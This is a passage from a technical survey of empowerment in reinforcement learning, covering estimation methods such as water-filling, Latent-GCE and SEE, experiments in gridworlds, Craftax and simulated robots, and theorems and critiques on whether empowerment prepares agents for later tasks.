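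The next experiments used worlds with too many states for the exact method. In one, the agent needed a key to open a door between two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze from a source at the bottom, and the agent, which had nine actions, saved itself by walling off a corridor. In a simple 3D simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator. Being caught didn't kill the agent but moved it to a random place, so it lost control over its position.

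All these experiments used a horizon of five steps, so they show that the method can handle many states but not that it can handle long horizons. The method is also open-loop, and training can be unstable because the decoder learns from sequences supplied by the mixture while the mixture changes to suit the decoder. Later researchers found that this instability was a problem even with a pendulum.

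### Linear worlds and water-filling

Another approach simplifies the world instead of the search. Over a short time, the effect of a small push is roughly proportional to its size, so one can write the outcome as

S′ = G(s)·A + noise,

apart from a constant that doesn't affect empowerment. A lists the pushes in a sequence, and G(s) is a matrix that gives the effect of each push on each quantity the agent senses. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into separate channels, each with its own response strength ρᵢ. If the noise follows a bell curve, empowerment is given by the formula that Tiomkin and colleagues used for the pendulum, E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where σᵢ is the power the agent spends on channel i.

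Engineers find the best division of power by a procedure known as water-filling:

σᵢ = max(L − 1/ρᵢ, 0), with L chosen so that the σᵢ add up to the total power P.

Power is divided among the channels like water filling a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor has a height of 1/ρᵢ in each channel, so it is lowest where the response is strongest, and L is the water level. For example, if two channels have strengths 4 and 1, their floors are at 0.25 and 1. With 0.5 units of power, the water rises to 0.75, which is below the weaker channel's floor, so all the power goes to the stronger channel and empowerment is 0.79 bits. With 2 units, the water rises to 1.625, and the stronger channel receives 1.375 units and the weaker one 0.625. Empowerment is then 1.70 bits, compared with 1.58 if all the power had gone to the stronger channel.

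A longer horizon only adds columns to the matrix. Tiomkin and colleagues divided their half-second horizon for the pendulum into one-millisecond steps, which makes 500 columns. Even with only two levels of torque, an exhaustive search would have to consider 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences. They report that an ordinary computer can easily do the decomposition for up to a few hundred dimensions.

The approximation requires equations of motion, or at least enough data to estimate how the system responds near its current state. It also assumes that effects change smoothly. When an agent is one step away from a box, a small push doesn't move the box but a larger one does, so a calculation based on small pushes can miss the agent's influence on the box. The assumption also fails in a game where one action crafts a pickaxe, because that action can't be made smaller.

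The total power P is also a free choice, and it can change which state ranks highest. Suppose one state has a single channel of strength 4 and another has two channels of strength 2. With half a unit of power, the first state scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.58. With four units, the first scores 2.04 and the second 2.32. In the same way, a controller may leave a pendulum hanging at the bottom if its formula assumes a strong enough motor.

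### Learning a linear model

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the convenient formula but does not require the real world to be linear. Its method, Latent-GCE, learns a description of the world in which the linear equation holds approximately.

1. One network encodes each observation as a short list of numbers, and another does the same for each sequence of actions.
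2. A third network looks at the encoded starting state and produces a matrix G for it.
3. The program multiplies G by the encoded actions to predict the encoded observation at the end of the sequence.
4. Training penalises wrong predictions, as well as encodings from which the original observations and actions can't be recovered.
5. Water-filling turns G into an empowerment score, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses as its reward.

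Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with two variational methods, including that of Mohamed and Rezende. All three moved a ball to the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. It also swung the pendulum up using only 64-by-64-pixel images, which it received in pairs so that it could infer the speed. Mohamed and Rezende's method didn't give the upright position a high score in this test. On the cart-pole, Latent-GCE learned about as fast as an agent with a hand-written reward for keeping the pole near vertical, and balanced it about as well.

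Their hardest test was the hopper, the one-legged robot that DIAYN had also controlled. With a horizon of 64 steps, Latent-GCE kept it standing for a 200-step episode, whereas random actions made it fall. In a separate test, they combined empowerment with a task reward. An agent could reach its goal through a narrow tunnel or take a longer route through a wider one. It chose the wider tunnel more consistently as empowerment was given more weight in its reward.

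The hopper is still a small world compared with a game that has tools, weather and enemies. A learned matrix is reliable only for the kinds of action sequence the agent has tried, and a sequence for three motors over 64 steps has 192 numbers. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent needs experience of many sequences in the states where it has the most control, and that this experience becomes harder to obtain as dimensions are added. The size of the score is also somewhat arbitrary. The formula assumes a fixed amount of noise in the encoded world, so if the encoder doubles all its numbers, every state appears to offer more control.

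### Skills as probes of empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues avoid action sequences. Their method, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), trains a skill policy that learns many skills, as in the previous section, and a seeking policy that learns to go where those skills work best. Each training episode has two phases.

1. The seeking policy controls the agent for 100 steps and leaves it in some state s₀.
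2. The program draws a skill label z at random, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to infer the label from s₀ and a state at a random later moment.
4. The skill policy receives a reward when the classifier can identify its label.
5. A value network learns how much of this reward each skill can expect from any given starting state. The average over eight random skills is the estimate of that state's empowerment.
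6. The seeking policy receives this estimate as its reward.

As with other skill learners, the average reward gives a lower bound:

average value of the skills from s₀ ≤ effective empowerment from s₀ ≤ potential empowerment of s₀.

If the skills' average reward is 1 bit in a corner and 3 bits in the middle of a room, the seeking policy does better by going to the middle. The estimate is closed-loop because the skills respond to what the agent senses. The value network generalises from the states where the agent has practised, so the method doesn't require listing action sequences or visiting every state.

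Ji and colleagues prove that, for a fixed starting state, alternately fitting a perfect classifier and improving the skill policy never reduces the mutual information. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

### Ants, balls and blocks

The first tests used two simulated bodies, the four-legged "ant" in a walled arena with a ball and a robotic gripper with three cubes in a corner. The researchers chose which quantities the classifier received as input, which determined what kind of control would count.

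| Task | What the classifier sees | Where the seeking policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in the arena | all 42 measured quantities | to the central area | spread out across the arena |
| Ant with the ball | the ball's position | to the ball | kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper with cubes | the cubes' positions | behind the cubes | knock them in different directions |

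In each case, the seeking policy stopped where the skills could do many different things. The ant with the ball had a head start, because it began four fifths of the way from its usual starting point to the ball, but the gripper began far from the cubes.

Ji and colleagues ran the 2015 variational method and Latent-GCE on the same tasks. With both methods, the ant barely moved and did not reach the centre. Neither method got the agent to the ball consistently, and with Latent-GCE the agent sometimes kicked the ball into the corner of the arena, where it could do less with it. With both methods, the agent disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them.

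These comparisons may exaggerate SEE's advantage because Ji and colleagues may have used a weak version of the 2015 method. The original code was missing for that method and incomplete for Latent-GCE, so they had to write their own versions. When they first tried these on a pendulum and a ball in a box, their Latent-GCE gave the right states high scores in both. Their version of the 2015 method failed in both, even though that method had found the centre of the box in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

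They also removed parts of SEE one at a time to see which were necessary. In one variant, the agent always began its skills at the usual starting point instead of wherever the seeking policy had taken it. It still learned meaningful skills there, but the seeking policy no longer reached the centre or the cubes reliably. An agent can hardly estimate how useful its skills would be where it has never practised them.

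With the more flexible classifier described in the previous section, the ball visited only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the full method. In the arena task without the ball, the ant behaved worse even though its estimated empowerment was higher. Even SEE's usual, more restricted classifier can detect movements too small to matter, so the researchers added noise to the classifier's input states in all three tasks.

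The remaining variant concerns whether SEE measures empowerment at all. Effective empowerment, I(Z; S₊ | s₀), takes the starting state as given. In the ant and gripper tasks, SEE instead trained its classifier on pairs of states from anywhere within a skill. For such pairs,

I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊ | S₀).

The first term on the right is zero when a skill begins, because the agent's position can't yet depend on a label drawn at random. Halfway through a skill, the position already reveals the label, so the total includes differences that arose earlier. A stricter version of SEE removes this error by copying a state in the simulator and starting new skills from the copy. It also worked with the ball and the cubes. With all 42 quantities of the ant, however, the classifier relied on tiny differences and the seeking policy hardly moved. The less strict version produced better behaviour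 in that task.

### A game with 22 achievements

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. An agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings. It has 17 actions, so there are about 4 × 10²⁴ possible action sequences over just 20 steps.

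Ji and colleagues used the stricter version of SEE here and gave the classifier only the agent's inventory, so that a skill couldn't earn a reward by lowering the agent's health, for example. After a billion steps of training without reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier result without the game's reward was about 5.5. It came from the method in Mohamed and colleagues' *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, which rewards an agent for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict.

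The two figures are not quite comparable. The stricter version of SEE practises skills from copied states, and Ji and colleagues did not count these practice steps in the total. It took 0.9 practice steps for each counted step, so a billion counted steps of training required about 1.9 billion steps of simulation. The achievements also came from both policies. In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in its 100 steps. The skill policy then made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy, depending on the label.

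The estimate of empowerment rose with the number of achievements, but the agent that unlocked the most achievements was trained with a reward that did not give a valid lower bound on empowerment. To give a valid bound, SEE has to subtract from each skill's score a correction that depends on how well other labels would have scored. This correction discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out at first and phased it in between 600 million and 1.6 billion steps. An agent with the full correction from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. The agent trained without it unlocked more than nine, the highest count.

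Similarly, when Ji and colleagues tried the cruder classifier in the game, the empowerment estimate collapsed, but the agent still unlocked many achievements. Practising distinguishable skills from a range of starting points seems to produce much of the useful behaviour, even when a poor measure of control guides the seeking policy.

### Shelters, tools and enemies

Supporters had long predicted that an agent seeking control in a rich world would gather resources, change its surroundings and protect itself. In the game, the agents collected wood and saplings and used a crafting table to make further tools. Early in training, they learned to build "houses" out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. They also avoided or killed zombies and skeletons.

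For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was one point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. SEE's behaviour therefore isn't just a by-product of avoiding death. Tools let an agent bring about more outcomes, even when it doesn't need them to stay alive.

The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than for the achievement count, which is averaged over five training runs, with 128 new worlds per run. The examples of tool use and of fighting or avoiding enemies each come from a single run. The pictures of structures come from all five runs, but the researchers selected the episodes. These examples show that the agents can do these things, but not how often they do them or whether they live longer as a result.

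The houses have another possible explanation. Placing a table uses up wood and planting uses up a sapling, so both actions change the inventory, which is the classifier's only input. An agent could place objects only to make its skill recognisable, and the objects might happen to form a wall. Agents built at night, when enemies were around, which suggests that the houses were for protection. Counting how often agents build with and without enemies nearby would be a stronger test.

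The SEE agent fails to unlock 14 or 15 of the 22 achievements in a typical episode. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) classes only four of Crafter's achievements as hard: collecting a diamond, making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword and defeating a zombie. A standard agent can learn all the others from the game's reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can learn at least ten of the achievements that SEE misses in a typical episode. In the full version of Craftax, a larger game, *Craftax* (2024) reports that agents trained on the game's reward quickly master most of the basic achievements.

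Part of the reason may be that SEE gives less weight to later states, with an average horizon of about 20 steps in the game. To get a diamond, the agent must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond, and it needs a furnace and coal along the way. SEE also scores a state by what the agent's current skills can do there. Until the agent has learned to use iron, standing next to iron adds little to the estimate, however much control the iron could eventually provide.

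## Does more control prepare an agent for later tasks?

The SEE agent gathered wood and made tools before it had any task. Supporters of empowerment expect this to help later, since an agent with many options should be ready for most tasks someone might give it. Salge and colleagues use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can decide this without imagining how their lives would go in each case. Salge and colleagues call this advantage preparedness and propose empowerment as a way to measure it.

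An agent that prepares in this way first moves to a state with many options and waits there. When a task arrives, it stops seeking empowerment and pursues the task. An agent seeking empowerment won't go to a goal with few options, which is a known exception to the AI hypothesis, but this is less serious here because the agent can still go there once it has a reason to. How well this works depends on whether the most empowered state is also a good place to wait.

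### Central cells and central states

If an agent will have to go to some cell in a maze but doesn't yet know which, the best place to wait is the cell with the shortest average distance to all the others. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues compared this average distance with empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which means the agent could reach about 23 cells from the least empowered cell and 85 from the most empowered. Cells with more empowerment generally had a shorter average distance, although the match was rough.

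The agreement is useful because an agent can work out its empowerment from its surroundings alone, but needs the whole map to work out average distances. Klyubin and colleagues expected the two measures to diverge if a predator entered the maze. Empowerment would then be the better guide, because it would fall wherever the predator could catch the agent, while the average distances would stay the same.

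Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), repeated the comparison in two much larger worlds. They used closeness centrality, a standard measure from the study of networks:

closeness of v = (g − 1) / Σ d(v,u).

Here g is the number of states, d(v,u) is the fewest actions that take the agent from v to u, and the sum runs over all other states u. A state is central if the agent can reach the other states from it in few actions.

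The first world was the open grid with a pushable box. Anthony and colleagues treated each combination of agent and box positions as one state, and found 419,121 states within 30 actions of the start. When the box was within the agent's horizon, empowerment and centrality rose together. When it was farther away, all states had the same empowerment, although some were more central than others.

The second world was an artificial network of 400,000 states in which a few states had many connections and most had few, as with pages on the web. Even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality among the most central states. The correlation weakened with longer horizons because nearly all states scored the same. Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent should begin with the shortest horizon and lengthen it only if it can't see any differences in empowerment between states.

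Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody knew in which worlds the correlation would hold. It would fail, for example, in a world with separate regions that follow different rules, because the agent could learn nothing about the other regions from its surroundings. Centrality is also an incomplete measure of preparation, because it gives the average number of steps to a destination. It suits an agent whose tasks are all to reach some place and whose actions always work.

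### The radius of an agent's possible futures

In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues replaced these correlations with theorems that also apply to noisy worlds. They describe each behaviour by its state occupancy, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state:

p(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ pₜ(s).

Here pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a value closer to 1 gives later steps more weight.

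Let P(s₀) be the set of all occupancies that the agent can produce from the starting state s₀. The first theorem is

potential empowerment of s₀ = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and q can be any probability distribution over states.

Potential empowerment can be explained in terms of a forecaster who must predict where the agent will be without knowing which behaviour it will choose. The forecaster can make only one forecast, q. If the agent's actual occupancy is p, then D(p‖q) is how many more bits of surprise the forecaster experiences, on average, than someone who knew p. The forecaster chooses q to make the largest value of D(p‖q) across the agent's possible behaviours as small as possible. That smallest achievable value is the agent's potential empowerment.

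If the agent stands in front of three one-way doors, and we ignore the time it spends there, the best forecast gives each door a probability of one third. Whichever door the agent takes, the forecast is off by log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same value we get by counting the outcomes. Geometrically, the forecast is the centre of the set P(s₀), and potential empowerment is the set's radius. The best skills all lie at the edge, at the same distance from the centre.

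Ji and colleagues conclude that highly empowered states are central. The theorem is about how much the possible futures from a single state differ, so a state is central if its futures differ more than those of other states, even if it isn't in the middle of the map.

They illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and at the top is a key that lets it into areas it can't otherwise enter. An agent that sought potential empowerment went past the middle of the grid to the top, picked up the key and only then settled in the middle. An agent in the middle cell has more possible futures with the key than without it. But the researchers had computed the empowerment of every state from the exact rules of the grid, so the agent didn't have to discover what the key was for.

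### Doorways and time saved

The second result expresses potential empowerment as time saved. Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts to end up in a particular state, and returns to s₀ before each one. It could draw a new skill at random for every attempt, or it could use the same skill z every time. Let T(s₊) be the average number of attempts it needs to end up in s₊ with random skills, and T(s₊|z) the average number with skill z. Then

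potential empowerment of s₀ = max over sets of skills of the average of [log₂ T(s₊) − log₂ T(s₊|z)].

The average covers the skills and the states they lead to. For example, if an agent has eight skills that always lead to eight different rooms, it needs eight random attempts on average to reach a given room but only one with the right skill. The reduction is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits.

The formula counts attempts, not steps, so distance matters only indirectly, because an attempt may end before the agent reaches a distant room. Ji and colleagues also derive a version for an agent that follows one skill after another without returning to the start. This version uses a measure of travel time that still makes sense in continuous worlds, where an agent almost never hits an exact point.

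They connect the result with bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms. An agent in a doorway has to commit to one side to get anywhere quickly. They tested this on 8 by 8 grids divided by a wall with an opening. When the agent looked about 20 steps ahead on average (γ = 0.95), empowerment was highest at the opening, whether it was in the centre or in a corner. When the agent looked only about one step ahead (γ = 0.5), empowerment was still high at a central opening, but it was higher in the middle of each room than at a corner opening.

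The grids show that bottlenecks can rank highest, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. The formula doesn't prove that they always do, because it holds for every state.

### A guarantee for unknown rewards

Neither the radius nor the time saved involves a task. To connect empowerment with tasks, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that waits in s₀ with a set of learned skills. A reward r(s) then appears in every state, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its adaptation score is

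J(s₀) = average over possible rewards of [max over z of Σ p(s|z) r(s)],

where p(s|z) is the occupancy that skill z produces from s₀.

Each state's reward is drawn at random from its own bell curve with an average of zero, independently of the others, so the tasks don't favour any state. In the basic case, the variance of each reward equals the number of states. With this scaling, describing one state as two doesn't in itself change an agent's prospects. An agent with a single skill would expect a reward of zero, so the score measures how much an agent gains from being able to choose between skills.

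The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states:

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The mutual information is in nats, and the result is about 0.34 points of reward per bit. With the best possible skills, the mutual information equals the potential empowerment of s₀. A highly empowered state therefore guarantees a certain average reward on tasks not yet specified.

The proof has two steps. First, an agent that can choose between a particular skill and the average of all its skills gains whenever the two earn different rewards, and it gains more on average when their occupancies are farther apart. Second, the mutual information can be large only if the skills' occupancies are far from their average, so high mutual information implies a large average gain.

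The guarantee is quite loose. An agent that can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment, which guarantees 0.34 points, but it can expect 0.80. With eight certain outcomes, it is guaranteed 1.03 points and can expect 4.03. Both examples leave out the time spent in the starting state. Ji and colleagues also found in their tests that the guarantee became looser as they added outcomes and tighter as the actions became more reliable.

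This is the first general result that supports the AI hypothesis, but it depends on an unusual set of tasks. In most real tasks, similar states have similar rewards and many differences between states don't matter. In this set, neighbouring cells are as likely to have very different rewards as cells at opposite ends of the world.

### Two certain outcomes or three uncertain ones

An agent can't use a lower bound to decide which of two states is the better place to wait, because the state with the smaller bound may still have the higher score. Suppose one state leads to two possible outcomes and another leads to three. All outcomes are permanent, and their rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

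In the first state, the agent can choose either outcome and always gets it, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. Its expected reward is 0.56σ, the average of the better of two such rewards.

In the second state, the agent can aim for any of the three outcomes, but it hits its target only 80% of the time and ends up at each of the other two 10% of the time. Its empowerment is

log₂ 3 − (0.8 × log₂ 1.25 + 0.2 × log₂ 10) = 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits.

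If the rewards are r₁, r₂ and r₃, an agent that aims for the first outcome can expect

0.8r₁ + 0.1r₂ + 0.1r₃ = 0.7r₁ + 0.1(r₁ + r₂ + r₃).

The last term is the same whichever outcome the agent aims for, and it averages zero. The best of three rewards is 0.85σ on average, so the agent can expect a reward of 0.7 × 0.85σ = 0.59σ.

An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore wait in the first state, although it would get slightly more reward on average from the second. Misses greatly reduce the information that empowerment measures, because they make it harder to infer what the agent was aiming for. They reduce the average reward less, because the agent still receives whatever the other outcome is worth. A third option also makes it more likely that there is something good to aim for.

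Which state ranks higher depends on how reliable the agent is. The first state is better by both measures when the hit rate is below about 78%, and the second is better by both when it is above about 90%. The two measures rank the states differently only between those rates. Ji and colleagues' example uses a hit rate of 77%, which gives 0.57 bits. It also gives the rewards a greater spread when there are more outcomes, as in their theorem, and this greater spread puts the second state ahead. If the spread were the same in both states, the first would score 0.56σ and the second 0.55σ.

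The loss in this example is small, about 5% of the expected reward. An agent could often accept that loss to use a rule that doesn't require knowing the task. In other worlds, though, empowerment may be unrelated to how well the agent is prepared.

### Differences too small to matter

In a continuous world, an agent may be able to reach infinitely many distinct states that are all practically the same. Ji and colleagues construct an example for any number of skills, K. Each skill takes the agent in one step to a different point, where it stays. All the points lie within a distance ε of some central point. The agent's empowerment is

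γ log₂ K,

because its final position reveals the skill unless the observer happens to look while the agent is still at the start. Now suppose that the reward is smooth, so that it changes by no more than 1 point per unit of distance. The expected rewards of any two skills then differ by at most 2γε.

For example, a robot arm might be able to put a cup down at 1,024 different positions within a millimetre of the centre of a table. If γ is 0.99, the arm has 9.9 bits of empowerment. If moving the cup by a metre changes the reward by at most 1 point, the choice among the 1,024 positions makes a difference of less than 0.002 points. Another arm that could put the cup down only at the two ends of a two-metre table would have 0.99 bits, but its choice could make a difference of almost 2 points.

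As the number of points grows, empowerment grows without limit, while the value of the choice stays just as small. The earlier theorem still holds, but it assumes that neighbouring states have independent rewards. Its proof doesn't work when the reward is smooth, because nearby points are then worth nearly the same.

Skill learners run into this problem in practice when they stand still in a hundred slightly different poses. Sensor noise keeps empowerment finite because the agent can't tell the closest points apart, but it doesn't make the remaining differences useful. Ji and colleagues argue that a version of empowerment for large continuous worlds must measure distance between outcomes in a way that also reflects reward.

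### Control over the wrong things

The guarantee also requires tasks that have no preference among states. If the rewards vary more in some respects than in others, the theorem becomes

J(s₀) ≥ √λ × I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)),

where λ is the variance of the rewards in the respect in which they vary least, on a scale where rewards without preferences have λ = 1. If there is some respect in which they don't vary at all, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

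Without the guarantee, the agent may still be well prepared, but Ji and colleagues show that it can also be completely unprepared. In their example, the agent can again choose among K permanent outcomes, so its empowerment is γ log₂ K. The reward varies between tasks, but within each task it is the same for all K outcomes. An agent with eight outcomes and γ = 0.99 has almost 3 bits of empowerment, yet its adaptation score is zero because every skill earns the same reward.

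A robot in a room full of light switches can produce many patterns of light, while a robot in a kitchen with a single working tap can only turn the water on or off. The first robot has far more empowerment, but the second is better prepared if its owner is likely to ask for a glass of water. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can produce, and identifying the ones that later tasks will depend on requires information about those tasks.

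### The policies that skills leave out

An agent in a good position also needs suitable skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examines which tasks an agent could solve with the skills that maximise mutual information. It assumes perfect learning and a reward that depends only on the state.

They also described each policy by its state occupancy. The possible occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the occupancies, so every reward has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some reward. An agent with one skill for each corner could solve any task by picking the right skill.

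Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners of the polytope, because moving a skill outwards from the interior makes it easier to distinguish from the others. Each skill is therefore the best possible policy for at least one task. But there are far too few skills to cover every corner. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, whereas maximising mutual information generally produces no more than |S| different skills. With 25 states and five actions, that is at most 25 skills for up to 300 quadrillion corners.

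A counting argument explains the limit on the number of skills. At the maximum, every skill the agent uses must be equally far from the average occupancy. The average is a list of |S| probabilities that add up to one, so |S| − 1 numbers determine it, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation that these |S| unknowns must satisfy. With |S| skills, the equations determine all the unknowns, so the agent can use more skills only if further corners happen to lie at exactly the right distance.

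Extra labels therefore only duplicate existing skills. In one world with three states, mutual information was highest with only two skills, and a third would have lowered it. Eysenbach and colleagues also included the agent's actions in the mutual information, but in their example this still found only three of the six corners.

These results apply to an agent that picks one skill and keeps to it. A controller that switches between skills can produce behaviour that no single skill contains, as the half-cheetah did when it jumped hurdles. But switching may not be enough to produce the best behaviour for every task.

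Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more favourable result, for an agent that uses its skills as a starting point for further learning. Let ρ be the occupancy the agent starts with and ρ* the one it ends up with. Its loss on a task is its remaining shortfall in reward compared with the best policy, plus D(ρ*‖ρ), which represents the effort of changing its behaviour. The agent chooses ρ* to minimise this loss. If an opponent picks the reward that makes the loss largest, the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and the loss equals the maximum mutual information.

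The agent can start from this average by drawing one of its skills at random. But the theorem assumes that the agent can then change its occupancy directly, as if it already knew how each policy change would affect the states it visits. A real agent has to learn this by trial and error, so the best starting point in theory may not be the best one in practice.

### Pre-training in gridworlds

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested two starting points for agents that learned by trial and error to find a goal in a gridworld with five actions. Before they had a goal, some agents learned a policy that headed for states with high potential empowerment. Others learned the mixture of actions that achieves the maximum mutual information in the agent's current state. Schneider and colleagues associate this mixture with the starting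 point that Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem favours.

Both groups then learned to reach their goals with less practice than agents that started from scratch, and the agents that had learned to seek empowered states needed the least. This suggests that seeking empowered states can be useful preparation for ordinary learning. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the worst possible reward and an idealised way of learning.

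Pre-training helped less with a horizon that was too short, and also with one so long that the scores became nearly uniform. Schneider and colleagues therefore added up the empowerment for all horizons and gave longer ones less weight:

discounted empowerment of s = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k = 0, 1, 2, … up to the length of an episode.

Eₖ₊₁ is the empowerment for a horizon of k + 1 steps, and λ is a discount factor, set to 0.95 and unrelated to the variance λ above. A policy trained on this sum did at least as well as those trained on a single horizon, and the exact value of λ made little difference. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose a horizon for each world.

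The benefit also depended on how the agent learned its task:

- REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if the episode went well, gained clearly from pre-training. It also gained in a grid where the agent sometimes veered to the left or right.
- An actor-critic agent, which also learns to predict its future reward, gained less.
- PPO, a more advanced method of the same family, showed no clear gain.
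- For DQN, which learns the value of each action, the paper reports faster learning and a better final result in one place but calls the difference comparatively minor in another.

Schneider and colleagues think that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that PPO and DQN benefit less because they already have other ways to achieve this. But the tasks differed too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the task. The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their position and practised a single goal in each run, with one run for each of the 835 possible goals. The PPO and DQN agents received images showing both the agent and the goal, and the goal changed from episode to episode.

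All these worlds were small enough for the researchers to compute the empowerment of every state before training began. The tasks also suited the method, because an agent that has to reach an unknown cell benefits from heading for a central one, as in the 2005 maze. Schneider and colleagues expect larger gains in complex worlds, where learning from scratch is harder, but they leave that test to future work. That test would have to include tasks that depend on only a few of the things the agent can control, because the theory's guarantee does not cover them.

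## Is reward replaced or moved into the design?

A designer who knows what later tasks will depend on can restrict the empowerment calculation to those things. Ji and colleagues did this with a simulated ant, which walked to the middle of its arena when the calculation included all its measured quantities and to the ball when it included only the ball's position. They never rewarded the ant for approaching the ball, but they had decided that the ball mattered. A sceptic can therefore say that empowerment only moves the designer's wishes from the reward into the choice of sensors, actions, horizon and noise level, where they are harder to notice.

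Salge and colleagues suggest steering an agent through the choice of sensors. For example, a designer who wants the agent to concentrate on moving around can calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

### Settings that change the behaviour

Numerical settings can matter as much as sensors. In simulations by Salge and colleagues, some choices of time step and power limit made a pendulum swing back and forth indefinitely instead of balancing. With a strong enough motor, the pendulum stayed at the bottom, because a strong motor can force it from there into many positions, while a weak one has to rely on the pendulum's own motion.

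The power limit in Salge and colleagues' formula doesn't describe a real motor very well. It restricts the average squared strength of the pushes, and they chose it because it makes the mathematics manageable. They point out that a robot arm would more naturally have a fixed range of accelerations. Only the ratio of power to noise enters the formula, so a designer who assumes less noise can change the ranking of states just as much as one who assumes a stronger motor.

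The designer must also include noise, because without it an agent could encode unlimited information in the exact strength of a single push. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent with no limit on its actions will learn to make them larger and larger, because larger actions are easier to tell apart.

Rounding can create preferences too. Suppose an agent on a line can stay where it is or move 0.2 units either way, and the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, every action leads to a position that rounds to 1, so the agent has zero empowerment. At 1.5, it can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. The agent would therefore move to the halfway points, even though the line is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues, who give a version of this example, note that the difference would be genuine if the agent's sensor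 had that resolution. Otherwise, the difference is an artifact of the rounding.

### Settings that describe a body

Defenders of empowerment reply that most of these settings describe the agent's body. An engineer can measure the limits of a robot's motors and sensors once and use the figures for every task. Salge and colleagues accept that some minor parameters depend on the agent's surroundings, but they emphasise how widely the same principle applies. Researchers have used empowerment to swing up pendulums, find central places in mazes, lead agents to movable objects and shape the evolution of sensors, whereas a reward for keeping a pole upright would be useless in a maze.

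A choice of sensors also specifies much less than a reward does. The designer made the ball matter by including its position in what the ant senses, but didn't specify where to kick it, and the ant learned to kick it in several directions. A reward for scoring in one goal would have encouraged only one direction. The designer didn't need to know how an ant should approach a ball, either.

These replies work for settings that an engineer could choose without knowing what the machine is for. Motor strength and camera accuracy are such settings, but the choice of the ball isn't. In both tests, the ant had the same body and its policies could use all the measured quantities. Only the input to the skill classifier changed, and Ji and colleagues changed it to specify what kind of control should count.

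Task knowledge can also enter when researchers choose between versions of a program. Ji and colleagues warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour, so they also measured how close their agents came to the centre, the ball or the cubes, and how many achievements the agents unlocked in the game. The agents never received these scores, but the researchers used one kind of classifier for the continuous tasks and another for the game because each had produced better behaviour in that setting. A designer who applies the method to a new world may have to repeat that comparison, which requires some idea of what good behaviour looks like.

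### The Tragedy of the Greek Gods

Trying to stay neutral by letting the agent sense and do as much as possible usually makes matters worse. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of the number of distinguishable sensor readings. If an agent reaches one of these limits everywhere, every state gets the same score, so empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another.

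An agent with too much power can have the same empowerment everywhere, as when a long horizon lets it reach every cell of a room from every other. Sensing too much has the same effect. If the agent on the open grid has a sensor that records all its past actions, each of its 3,125 five-step action sequences produces a different reading. Its empowerment is then 11.61 bits in the open, in a corner, and at the bottom of a pit, where its actions change nothing except the record.

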